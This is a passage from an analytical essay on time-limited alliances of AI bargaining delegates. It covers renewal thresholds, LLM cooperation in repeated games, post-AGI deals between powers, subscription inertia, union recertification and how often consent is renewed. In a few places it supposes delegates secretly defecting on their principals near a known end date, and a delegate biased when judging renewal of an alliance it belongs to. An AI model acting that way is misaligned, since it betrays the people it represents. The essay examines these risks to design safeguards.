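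p ≥ 20 / (17.5 + 10.8) ≈ 0.71

Shorter terms need a higher chance of renewal, because each new term is worth less.

| Length of term | Chance of renewal needed if lone defection pays 5 | If it pays 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 3 months | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 12 months | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 36 months | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Meeting these thresholds makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The thresholds also depend on what the delegates believe. If they think the tenants are about to leave, they may start cheating, which gives the tenants a good reason to leave. Satisfied tenants who forget to respond to the renewal notice lower p just as dissatisfied ones do.

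A sunset clause is only useful if the tenants might let the alliance lapse, so p should not be too close to 1. Ordinary temptations leave plenty of room, since p only has to be above 0.11. With the larger temptation, the tenants must be at least 71% likely to renew, so the delegates' honesty depends on the tenants being fairly predictable.

### How language models behave near the end

Not all language models reason this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. The prompt included the number of rounds.

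Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 started at or near 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, well above the 10% to 20% typical of people. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but notes that they may not apply backward induction.

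Even with a certain end, cooperation did not usually unravel fully from the first round. But in a mixed alliance, a tenant whose delegate cooperates to the end could lose badly in December to one whose delegate behaves like Gemini 3 Pro. The tenants also cannot rely on a model's record, because cooperation changed unpredictably between versions. It rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano.

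Hiding the end date seems to help. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many there would be, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The models could also talk to each other, which may explain part of the difference from Affonso's results.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that the game would end after each round, which is close to varying p. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, the rate at which Gemini returned to cooperation after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving. At 75%, Gemini defected unconditionally. On the payoffs used here, theory rules out cooperation only at 75%, so Gemini at least responded in the predicted direction.

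### A deal that cannot survive renewal

In the repeated game, both sides want the alliance to continue. A renewal date does more damage when one side stops needing the other, and the most serious argument against expiry concerns this case. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) accepts that people should usually delay lasting decisions until they know more, but argues that some valuable deals are possible only while people remain ignorant. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

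The main example is two great powers, such as the United States and China, racing to build advanced AI. Each has an even chance of winning an advantage so large that it ends up with 10,000 units of resources while the loser has 1. Forethought assumes that both have logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. On that scale 10,000 units count as 4 and a single unit counts as 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of

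0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

That has the same utility as a guaranteed 100 units. If the powers agree in advance to split the total equally, each gets 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If a sunset clause requires both powers to renew the split once they know who has won, the winner can keep 5,000 by renewing or take 10,000 by refusing, so it refuses. Both powers can foresee this at the start, so the temporary deal is worth no more to them than the original gamble.

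Renewing before the race ends does less harm, but the terms depend on how much the odds have changed. This table follows from Forethought's formula.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

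At 90%, both sides would still prefer an equal split to racing, but the weaker side would accept 3 units if it had to, so the stronger side can demand nearly everything. At 95%, the stronger side would rather race than accept half. Forethought worries that a fixed term would let whichever side is stronger at renewal rewrite the deal this way. It also worries that both sides would race to be stronger by the renewal date, which could break the agreement before it expired.

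Even so, Forethought considers staged agreements that cover, for example, only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years. Governments might not trust or understand the AI advice behind a permanent deal, and their values or ways of making decisions could change. A limited term reduces what they stand to lose from a mistake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and Forethought thinks this arguably made the treaty possible.

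A power strong enough to refuse renewal might also be strong enough to break a permanent promise. A reader made this point in a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, and noted that stronger parties have often broken their deals. The argument against expiry therefore applies only if something can make the winner keep its promise. Forethought discusses several possibilities, including AI systems that would punish their own side for defecting, a jointly built enforcement agency, and keeping the two powers' growth so evenly matched that no single betrayal is decisive, but it is unsure whether any of them would work. If none would, the loser gives up little by agreeing to a sunset clause, because the permanent deal was never secure.

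In arguing for short terms, Koremenos counts learning who gains as an advantage, because the parties can then correct a lopsided division. This is compatible with Forethought's argument. A coffee exporter with too large a quota still needed the other members to keep prices up, so they could bargain with it, whereas the winner in Forethought's argument doesn't need anyone. Learning who gains helps at renewal as long as the party that has done well would still lose something by leaving.

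### Sharing risks when anyone may leave

Economists have studied less extreme versions of this problem in villages and families, where people help one another through bad years without an enforceable contract. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, models two people whose incomes vary while their total stays the same. Each year the luckier one can share or keep everything. Sharing survives only if, for each of them in every year,

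utility of this year's share + value of future sharing ≥ utility of keeping this year's income + value of a future alone

In one example, each year one of two people, chosen with equal chances, gets an income of 1 and the other gets 0. Utility is the square root of income, and each person values next year half as much as this one (β = 0.5). Sharing equally for ever is worth about 1.41 to each. The lucky person can get 1.5 by keeping everything this year and living on their own income afterwards, so they leave. Equal sharing becomes possible once β reaches about 0.59. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, concludes more generally that sufficiently patient people share risks fully in the long run.

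A chance of lapse works like impatience in this example. If the arrangement survives each year with probability p, the condition becomes

β × p ≥ 0.59

Even people with a β of 0.95 would then need about a 62% chance of renewal every year. Kocherlakota's papers don't include this extension, but it follows from the same condition.

Adjusting the terms can preserve some arrangements that would fail under an equal split. In Kocherlakota's model, an efficient agreement keeps a partner who is tempted to leave by giving that partner more now and promising more later. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, find a similar rule for a firm and a worker who can both walk away at any time. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages that both would accept. If the current contract wage falls outside that range, it moves only to the nearest edge.

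Tenants could do the same without waiting for December. Suppose rents fall in one district, and its tenants, who currently get 35% of the alliance's gains, would now leave unless they got at least 40%. The alliance would raise their share to 40% and change nothing else. The others would stay as long as they still did better inside than outside.

But this works only while the lucky party expects to need help again. The rich partner in Kocherlakota's model knows that bad years will come. The winner in Forethought's case has won permanently, so no future share is worth more to it than taking everything now. Tenants can insure one another against a broken boiler even if membership is up for renewal, because it could happen to any of them next year. But a new railway station changes the value of one district for decades, and tenants there who had promised to share the gain could refuse to renew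 as soon as the city announced the route.

There is some evidence that people's freedom to leave limits how much they share. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, start from the finding that villagers' spending still rises and falls with their own incomes, so they do not pool their risks fully. They try to explain this by the lack of binding commitments. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out that such models usually let individuals leave, but not groups that keep cooperating afterward. In an alliance of 1,000, one tenant from the lucky district might lose by leaving alone, while 300 could leave together and form a strong alliance of their own. A shared renewal date makes that easier, because all 300 are free at once and none has to break a promise.

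But if tenants may already leave whenever they like, a sunset clause doesn't create this problem. Its main added drawbacks are that members who meant to stay may fail to renew, and that a joint exit becomes easier to organise.

### When members bet on the future

Delegates may also make deals that depend on their principals' different beliefs. Wei Dai's merged AI gives each original AI's utility a fixed weight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that when principals disagree about what will happen, fixed weights can make them all worse off by their own estimates.

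In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, a whole cake is worth 30, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will register the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that they will register it as green. They could agree to split it. But if Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects

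0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both prefer this to 20, and no robot with fixed weights would do it. Critch proves a general version of the result. An agent that leaves no such gains unclaimed must weight each principal in proportion to

starting weight × probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed

Power therefore moves towards whoever predicts better. Suppose two tenants start with equal weight. One thinks that rents have a 60% chance of rising in any month, and the other thinks 40%. If rents rise in eight of the next ten months, the ratio of their weights becomes

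(0.6 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 11.4

The first tenant now has about 92% of the weight and the second has 8%. Both accepted the bet in January because each expected to gain from it. In December the second tenant will probably refuse to renew unless the alliance restores her share, and if she can count on getting it back, the first tenant had nothing to gain from the bet.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) expect contracts between people with different beliefs to settle bets between them, but add that the parties benefit only if they honour the contract after the bets are settled. They leave the case where principals keep some control over the agent to future work. Critch also notes that his result ignores what each side could get by refusing to cooperate, which a party would consider at renewal.

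An alliance with a yearly term can still make bets that it settles within the year. The cake bet would cause no trouble if the robot handed over the cake before anyone had to renew, but a bet on rents over ten years would, because it outlasts the term. The theorem assumes that the principals know what they are agreeing to, so it leaves out an advantage of expiry. A tenant who never understood that she could lose most of her influence through bad predictions has good reason to want a way out.

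### Fixed terms and notice periods

Some cooperation requires one party to spend money long before it sees a return. Guriev and Kvasov (2005), in *Contracting on Time*, model a seller who keeps making improvements for one buyer. The buyer will leave when a better supplier appears, at a random date. The buyer has all the bargaining power, so the seller invests only as much as the contract protects.

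A fixed term provides the right protection only on the day the parties sign the contract. If a seller needs nine months of protection to invest the right amount, a nine-month contract signed in January will lead the seller to invest too little by February, when only eight months remain. The parties could fix this by continually replacing the contract with a new nine-month one. The model leaves out the cost of negotiating each new contract.

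A contract with no end date and a notice period gives the same incentive without the constant renegotiation. When discounting and wear on the investment are small, the best choices are

fixed term = (1 + R) / λ

notice period = R / λ

Here 1/λ is the expected length of the relationship, and R compares the investment's benefit to the buyer with its benefit to the seller. If the parties expect four years and R is 0.5, they need either a six-year term that they keep renewing or a two-year notice period. The term is always longer than the notice period by the expected length of the relationship. Real contracts look roughly like this. Contracts for petroleum coke or aluminium usually run for 8 to 20 years but can end on six months' to two years' notice.

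An alliance that ends in December would create the same problem for a landlord who is replacing ten boilers over ten months in return for longer leases. The landlord might reasonably stop replacing them by October. *The Dynamics of Productive Assets, Contract Duration and Holdup* finds that farm leases shorter than about three years give tenant farmers too little reason to invest in the soil. It proposes overlapping fixed terms with advance notice.

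The tenants could combine overlapping terms with reconsent by voting each December on the year after next. The landlord would then always have at least twelve months of protection, and the alliance would still end unless its members renewed it. But if they voted no, the delegates would know the end date a year ahead, and backward induction would apply from that day. Deciding in June about authority that ends in December has the same weakness, but for six months instead of a year.

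Guriev and Kvasov's model avoids this difficulty because a court can check whether the seller delivered. Advance notice therefore suits promises that a court or software can verify, such as installing a boiler or signing a lease. It does little for promises that parties keep only because they fear losing future cooperation, such as refusing a secret discount.

### Which alliances can bear a short term?

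Cooperation in the tenants' ordinary rent bargaining can probably survive a one-year term, and perhaps a shorter one. The gains arrive every month, and one private discount is worth little compared with another year of cooperation. With the payoffs above, even a three-month term needs only a 28% chance of renewal to sustain cooperation.

An alliance is in more danger when its members could profit greatly from a single betrayal, and reducing that profit helps more than lengthening the term. Extending the term from one year to three lowers the chance of renewal needed for cooperation from 0.71 to 0.57, while reducing the reward for betrayal from 23 to 5 lowers it to 0.11. If no delegate can see the other tenants' limits, as in Krier's bargaining club, a defector has no list of limits to sell.

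Short terms work badly for long-running bets, investments that take years to pay off, and insurance against lasting changes. A party that has already benefited can refuse to renew, and the others may not join if they expect this. Such promises should outlast the alliance's general authority, as a signed lease does. But an alliance could then escape its sunset clause by making everything it does a long-term promise, so the tenants would need to approve each promise separately and limit how much it covers.

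A short term could make a merger or a power-sharing deal between great powers worthless, because one side may no longer need the other when it ends. A permanent mistake would also be worst in these agreements. Forethought suggests a cap on how much anyone may commit through early deals, for example 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. Great powers could permanently promise each other a modest share and leave the rest open to later negotiation. The weaker side would then keep something even if the stronger side refused to give more, provided that someone could enforce the promise.

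## Who should have to renew, how often, and what should silence mean?

When the alliance asks its 1,000 tenants in December whether to continue, some won't answer. Some of these will be content and busy, some will want to leave but keep putting it off, and others will have forgotten that they belong. The alliance can't tell them apart, so a rule about silence has to treat them alike. Automatic renewal counts them all as staying, including those who want to leave, and a sunset clause counts them all as leaving, including those who are content. The best evidence on how many tenants each rule would miscount comes from subscriptions.

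### What happens when a payment card expires

When a bank replaces a subscriber's card because the old one expired or was stolen, the subscription usually ends unless she gives the seller the new details. That month, silence usually cancels the subscription instead of renewing it, for a reason unrelated to the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these card replacements to study ten large American subscription services, with records from a payment card network. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions, each with one card replacement 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

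In an ordinary month, about 2% of the original subscribers dropped out. In each of two months around a card replacement, about 8% did. These subscribers do not seem to have moved their spending to another card, because grocery purchases on the same accounts soon returned to their earlier level.

Einav and colleagues then modelled a subscriber whose interest in a service drifts over time but who considers the subscription only in some months. They estimate that, on average across the ten services, subscribers made an active decision in about 18% of months. If a service earns r times what fully attentive customers would have paid, inattention accounts for 1 − 1/r of its revenue.

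| Service | Revenue compared with attentive customers | Share of revenue due to inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Least affected of the ten | 1.14 times | 12% |
| Average of the ten | 1.87 times | 42% |
| Most affected of the ten | 3.30 times | 70% |

On these estimates, roughly two fifths of the apparent consent at a typical service was inertia.

The same data also fit a model in which subscribers pay full attention but find it a nuisance to change anything. In that model, revenue is 2.2 times what it would be without inertia. The difference matters a great deal for a sunset clause, because a new card releases inattentive subscribers from something they no longer want, but if people dropped out because typing in a card number was a bother, some of them lost a service they still liked. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, but they cannot separate the two with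 their data. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about 20% later came back, which suggests that some of the lapses were unwanted.

They also simulated a rule that would end every subscription after six months unless the customer renewed it. The rule removed 45% of the excess revenue in one model and 48% in the other, so more than half the effect of inertia remained even with two compulsory decisions a year. A yearly decision would leave even more of it.

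### Readers who expected to forget

Einav and colleagues studied existing subscribers. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, asked whether people foresee their own inertia and avoid it. In the summer of 2018 they randomised the trial offers that 1.39 million readers saw at the paywall of a large European newspaper. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. To cancel, a reader had to telephone, write or use a contact page.

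Because of inertia, a reader who no longer wanted the subscription had an 85% chance of failing to cancel it in any given month. At that rate, an unwanted subscription lasts about 5.7 extra months on average (0.85 / 0.15), and 14% of such readers are still paying after a year.

But Miller and colleagues estimate that between 83% and 92% of the inert readers knew they were inert. When the trial renewed automatically, 35% fewer people subscribed during the trial period, and 23% fewer subscribed at any point up to 20 months after it. Automatic renewal raised the number of subscriptions for several months, but after about a year the newspaper had fewer than it would have had if the trials had ended without renewing.

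This gives an alliance a selfish reason to adopt a sunset clause, since tenants who don't trust themselves to leave may be more willing to join. It also shows that a high renewal rate can be misleading. Among readers who took a trial, conversion to a paid subscription was 1,200% higher under automatic renewal, but that comparison leaves out everyone who saw the terms and declined the trial.

There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. First, fewer than one reader in 200 subscribed at all, and a tenant may be less wary of an alliance that never charges her card. Second, a newspaper reader whose trial has ended meets the paywall the next time she wants an article and can renew with a click, so Miller and colleagues assumed that nobody who wanted the newspaper would lose it by forgetting. A tenant whose alliance lapses in December may not notice until her lease comes up in August.

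### Wisconsin, where silence counts as no

Laws in two American states have made unions seek fresh consent from the workers they represent. Governors hostile to public-sector unions championed both laws, and both exempt police and firefighters, so neither is a neutral test of reconsent. Still, the vote counts are the closest thing to a record of what happens when an alliance must win its members' consent again every year.

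Under Act 10, a Wisconsin law of 2011, most public-sector unions must win an election every year to keep bargaining for their members. The Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission runs these elections. A union must file a request and pay a fee by a set deadline, and employees then have twenty days to vote by telephone or online. To win, the union needs yes votes from at least 51% of all eligible employees, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

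The Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission's *Votes Cast as of 12:00PM April 28 in Annual Certification Election* (2025) lists initial results for 78 groups of employees. In nine groups, the union fell short of the required votes from 51% of eligible employees. Across those nine, 105 people voted for their union, 4 voted against and 269 did not vote. No union had more votes against it than for it. Dodge County's highway workers voted 32 to 0 in favour, but needed 34 votes because 66 people were eligible.

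The next year's list, the Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission's *Votes Cast as of 12:00PM April 28 in Annual Certification Election* (2026), suggests that some of that silence was not opposition. The union in Dodge County passed with 33 votes out of 64, exactly the number it needed. Neither of the two employees in one sanitary district voted in 2025, but both voted yes in 2026. In the city of Schofield, all four employees voted yes in 2025, but only two voted in 2026, both in favour, and the union fell short.

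Unions that hold a recertification election usually win it. Wisconsin's largest teachers' union, WEAC (2024), reported that 98.7% of its local associations that sought recertification in November 2024 succeeded, with turnout above 76%. Wisconsin Radio Network's *Many Wisconsin public school unions vote to recertify* (2014) reports a similar success rate of 97% ten years earlier, though almost half of WEAC's groups had decided not to hold a vote. Some may have thought recertification wasn't worth seeking, because recognition brought little more than the right to negotiate pay rises tied to inflation. An alliance could likewise end because its organisers didn't call a vote, even if its members wanted it to continue.

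Wisconsin does protect existing bargains by letting a union that loses keep its status until its current contract expires. This is like a lapse that leaves signed leases in force. The law may not last, however. *Act 10* (Bauer, 2026) reports that a judge ruled against it in 2024, but that the ruling was on hold when an appeals court reversed it in July 2026. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Will Hear Act 10 Lawsuit* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's highest court agreed in November to take the case.

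### Florida, where members must pay to be counted

Florida began by tying union elections to dues payment instead of holding them every year. Under a 2023 law, a union must win a new election if fewer than 60% of the employees it could represent are paying dues, according to the Florida Senate's summary. A union below that level loses its status if it fails to petition for an election, Orlando Weekly explains. In *UFF v PERC* (2024), unions challenging the rule complain that the state counts dues payers on a single "snapshot" day.

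The same law stopped employers from deducting dues automatically from pay (WLRN, 2026). Members now had to arrange payment themselves, as subscribers do when their card changes, and the state then counted how many had done so. According to *From “Right-to-Work” to “No-Right-to-Exist”* (2026), more than 100 groups of employees lost their unions after October 2023, and an estimated 69,000 workers had lost representation by May 2025.

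It is hard to say how many of those workers wanted this. A Florida employee benefits from the union's contract whether or not she pays, so someone who likes the union can reasonably choose not to pay. Payment is therefore a poor measure of support, and a fee or a login would be an equally poor measure of whether a tenant wants her alliance to continue.

Florida changed its union election rule in 2026. For unions outside public safety, at least half of the employees must now take part, and at least half of those who take part must vote yes, according to the Florida Senate. The law took effect while United Teachers of Dade, the state's largest public-sector union, was holding a new election (Rivero, 2026, *DeSantis wants teachers' unions gone*).

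Under a turnout requirement of this kind, opponents can do better by not voting. If Dodge County's 66 highway workers had voted under Florida's rule in 2025, with 32 votes in favour and none against, turnout would have been 48.5% and the union would have lost. If one opponent had also voted no, turnout would have reached 50% and the union would have won by 32 to 1. A tenant who wanted to end an alliance under the same rule would therefore have a good reason to ignore the ballot.

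### Ten-year limits in Britain and Delaware

Britain chose a much longer term and an easier test for renewal. From 1984, a union that spent money on political causes had to ask its members at least every ten years whether to keep its political fund. Renewal needed only a majority of those voting, so abstentions did not affect the result. But if the union held no ballot, its authority for political spending expired. In the first round, in 1985 and 1986, every union that balloted its members kept its fund.

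The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished the ten-yearly ballot, and new members of a union with a political fund now contribute to it unless they opt out. Britain has thus moved from periodic reconsent by the whole membership to tacit consent with an individual right to refuse. Unions reliably won the ballots, so for many members they were probably a waste of money. But in the 1980s the ballots made unions campaign hard for their funds and explain to members what the money was for, and the new law doesn't give them the same reason to do so.

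In a voting trust, an arrangement even closer to an alliance of delegates, shareholders hand their shares to a trustee, who votes them as a block. Delaware once capped these trusts at ten years. Near the end of that term, shareholders could sign an extension of up to ten more years, which bound only those who signed. A shareholder who did nothing got her vote back, and the others could continue without her.

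In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1957), Delaware's Supreme Court struck down a shareholder agreement that pooled votes by giving a group of agents control of several companies' shares, because it was in substance a voting trust and hadn't followed the rules for one. A time limit on alliances would need similar policing, or delegates could avoid it by calling their alliance something else. Delaware dropped its ten-year cap on voting trusts in 1994 and now leaves the term to the parties. That may be reasonable for shareholders with lawyers, but a tenant who joined an alliance by tapping a button is less able to negotiate how long her consent lasts.

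### Whose silence should end what?

The simplest way to protect every member is to require all of them to renew, but it fails even when almost everyone is willing. If each of 100 principals renews with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all of them do so with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 1,000 principals, the chance that all of them renew is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. For an alliance of that size to survive a yearly vote nine times out of ten, each member could fail to renew no more than about once in 9,500 years. Requiring unanimity also gives every tenant a veto that she could sell.

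To compare the other rules, suppose that 700 of the 1,000 tenants want the alliance to continue and 300 want to leave, and that 60% of each group answer the notice. The alliance then receives 420 votes in favour and 180 against. Of the 400 silent tenants, 280 want to stay and 120 want to leave.

| Rule | Members in January | Lose an alliance they want | Stay in one they don't want |
|---|---|---|---|
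| Everyone must renew | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| More than half of all members must vote yes (close to Wisconsin's rule) | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Most of those voting must vote yes, and the result binds everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Automatic renewal, with a right to leave | 820 | 0 | 120 |
| Each member's authority lapses unless she renews | 420 | 280 | 0 |

Florida's newer rule would give the same result as the third row here, because 600 tenants took part.

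If renewal requires yes votes from a majority of all members, an alliance that 70% of them support can still lapse, and the result is very sensitive to turnout. With 1,000 tenants deciding independently, the alliance survives 99.9% of the time if each has a 55% chance of voting yes, and 0.1% of the time if that chance is 45%. A badly timed notice could account for the difference. Counting only the votes cast avoids this problem, but the 300 tenants who want to leave then stay under the alliance's authority unless they can also leave individually.

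Member-by-member lapse, which Delaware used for voting trusts, is the only rule in the table that keeps the alliance going without holding anyone in it against their will. However, it drops the 280 supporters who forget to renew, and the remaining 420 tenants have less leverage over a landlord than 1,000 would. Some tenants might want to renew only if enough others do. If 100 of the 420 had agreed to renew only if the alliance kept at least 500 members, they would drop out too, leaving 320. Software can collect such conditions and work out the result before anyone is committed, which would be tedious on paper.

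A grace period would bring back many of the 280. For a month after the lapse, the alliance could hold a silent tenant's place open without making any new commitment in her name, and her own delegate would tell her that the authority had ended. If half of the 280 came back, the alliance would have 560 members. The grace period must not extend the alliance's power, because that would amount to a month of automatic renewal.

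The case for a rule other than individual lapse is stronger when the benefit can't be divided. If a group of tenants has promised a landlord steady occupancy across a whole building, the promise may be worth nothing to him if a third of them drop out. Such a group may do better with a vote that binds everyone for a limited project, provided each tenant agreed to be bound when she joined.

### How long should a term be?

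A long term leaves people in alliances that no longer suit them, and a short one makes them spend time on renewals. Jefferson's nineteen years came from a table of deaths and balances neither cost. A rough calculation can. Let c be the cost to a tenant of one renewal, μ the chance each year that the alliance stops being good for her without her noticing, and d what she then loses per year. With a term of T years, her yearly cost is about

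c/T + μ × d × T/2

because a change that comes at a random moment goes unnoticed for half a term on average. The cost is lowest when

T = √(2c / (μ × d))

Suppose a renewal takes 15 minutes, which the tenant values at $5, and μ is 10%. If a contented tenant has a 10% chance of missing the notice and loses $100 when she does, each renewal costs her another $10 on average.

| Yearly loss from an alliance that no longer suits her | Best term if she never forgets | Best term if she sometimes forgets |
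|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| $100 | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| $600 | 5 months | 8.5 months |

The numbers are only illustrative, but because of the square root, an alliance that can do four times the damage needs a term half as long. Anything that makes accidental lapses less harmful, such as a grace period, also justifies a shorter term.

The first term should probably be shorter than later ones. In Einav and colleagues' data, subscriptions dropped about as much when a card was replaced after 6 months as after 12 or 18. An early interruption therefore ended roughly as many subscriptions as a late one, and ended them sooner. Tenants might first decide whether to renew after six months, then once a year or less often.

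The formula treats each alliance separately, but a person may belong to many. Someone with 40 alliances who spends 15 minutes a year on each would need

40 × 15 minutes = 10 hours

Few people would do this carefully. A survey cited by Einav and colleagues found that nearly 90% of consumers underestimated what they spent on subscriptions, and that the average respondent spent more than three times what they first guessed. People who can't keep track of what they pay for are unlikely to study 40 reports. If each alliance set its own term, the fortieth notice would probably get a quick tap or no answer, and either would be weak evidence of whether the person still consented.

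Longer terms for minor alliances would reduce the number of reviews. If 8 of the 40 alliances control rent, savings or medical care, the person could review those every year and the other 32 every four years. That averages 16 decisions a year, which take four hours. Someone would have to classify the alliances, and operators would want their own classified as minor. It would be better to classify an alliance by a limit on how much it may commit for each member than by its subject, because the delegate's credential could enforce the limit.

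### Should an event trigger reconsent?

Earlier sections gave reasons to ask tenants again when their delegate's model changes or the alliance makes a pact with a rival. Such triggers save attention in years when little changes, but they can easily take more than they save. If a tenant belonged to 40 alliances, and each replaced its model three times a year and asked for reconsent each time, the tenant would face 120 extra decisions a year, or 30 hours of work at 15 minutes per decision.

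An alliance could test a new model before deciding whether to seek reconsent. It might have the old and new models handle the same 200 of last year's bargains, and seek reconsent only if the results for any group of tenants differed by more than a margin the members had agreed in advance. Smaller differences would require only a notice and a chance to leave. An outside body would have to run the test, because the operator could otherwise choose bargains on which the two models agree. Even then, the test would miss differences that show up only in unfamiliar situations, so a fixed renewal date should remain as a backstop.

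Einav and colleagues suggest another trigger, requiring active renewal from customers who have stopped using a service. This works for a film library, where use leaves a record, but an alliance that bargains in the background may serve a tenant well for a year without her ever opening it. The nearest equivalent to use is contact, so the alliance could ask a tenant to renew early if she has not opened a report or answered a question for six months. The extra notices would go to the people whose silence is hardest to interpret, but the alliance would also have an incentive to count a stray click as contact.

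### One date or many?

All 1,000 tenants could renew on 31 December, or each could renew on the anniversary of joining. If the anniversaries were spread evenly over the year, about 83 tenants would decide each month.

If renewal dates are spread across the year, the alliance never faces a single day on which it might lose everyone, and delegates have no shared last month in which to start cheating. The alliance would also learn sooner that something is wrong. Suppose 80% of tenants normally renew. With 83 deciding each month, chance alone would typically move that figure by about four percentage points, so a fall to 60% after a bad decision in March would stand out by April. If everyone renewed on the same date in December, the drop would not show up until then.

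But spread-out dates make it harder for dissatisfied tenants to act together. If 300 of them want the rules changed, only about 25 can threaten to leave in any month, and the alliance can ignore them. A common date also gives tenants a reason to discuss the alliance at the same time, and lets journalists or a tenants' association examine it when people are paying attention. Wisconsin holds its elections in two common periods a year, one for school and state employees and one for most others, which makes it possible to publish and compare the results.

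If the tenants also vote on the rules every few years, they could all hold that vote on the same date, which would give an organised minority a chance to seek changes. Each tenant could still decide whether to renew on their own anniversary each year. Conditional renewals would still be difficult, because a tenant who will stay only if 500 others do can't know in March what the others will decide in October.

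### May a delegate renew for its principal?

A busy tenant might prefer to leave all this to her delegate, which has time to read 40 reports and which she already trusts to negotiate her rent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on whether people want this and how well it works. In the online experiment, 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that had a different private value for each player. In each game, players had one kind of AI help and could choose each turn whether to use it.

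| Kind of help | What the AI did | Change in group gains, in percentage points of the maximum | Preferred it for future games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Proposed a move, which the player could change | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own plan | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no veto | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI help. All three kinds ran on the same model. The comparison was with groups of people in an earlier experiment, who had achieved about 54% of the possible gains.

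Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract that groups gained significantly only with the Delegate, but that gain is no longer significant after they correct for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Their explanation is still plausible. In the Advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created more value than those the players devised alone, but players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions. They also had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI.

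The participants' preferences are more relevant to renewal than their gains. In total, 81% preferred an option that let them keep the final decision (the Advisor, the Coach or no help). The chip game had a correct answer because the experimenters fixed what each chip was worth, so a player who overrode good advice lost money. A tenant who rejects her delegate's advice to renew may be making a mistake, but she may also know something about her own plans that the delegate doesn't.

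A delegate that renews for silent tenants would also have to be quite accurate to be worth using. In the example above, 280 of the 400 silent tenants wanted to stay, so automatic renewal would be right for 70% of them without any information about them. Anthropic's book-trading agents matched their principals' choices 61% of the time after a five-minute chat. Choosing between books is a different task, and a delegate that had worked for a tenant for a year should do better. But if it were right for only 61% of the silent tenants, it would make 156 mistakes, compared with 120 for automatic renewal. Its mistakes might also be less random, because it takes part in the alliance it would be judging.

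A tenant could still delegate part of the work. Her delegate could read the report, compare it with her instructions and recommend an answer, as the Advisor did. She could also let it refuse a renewal but not grant one. If it refused by mistake, it would tell her that the alliance had lapsed, and she could reverse the refusal during the grace period. A mistaken renewal might go unnoticed for another year.

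For minor alliances, the tenant might go further and write a standing instruction to renew if her rent has risen by less than 3%, the model hasn't changed and nobody has altered the rules. This is better than a general permission to look after her housing because it expresses her own decision. But the instruction should expire after one or two renewals, because otherwise the alliance could continue indefinitely without a new decision from her.

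## How have holders of fixed-term power secured their own renewal?

Rules about silence and turnout help only if the people who hold power don't also control the vote on keeping it. The Second Triumvirate and Augustus in Rome, and Adolf Hitler's cabinet in Germany, all received power for a fixed number of years and kept it after those years ended. They had the backing of soldiers or police, and a tenants' alliance has neither. The yearly renewal of investment managers' contracts is a closer comparison, because nobody threatens the directors who vote on it.

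### An alliance that outran its term

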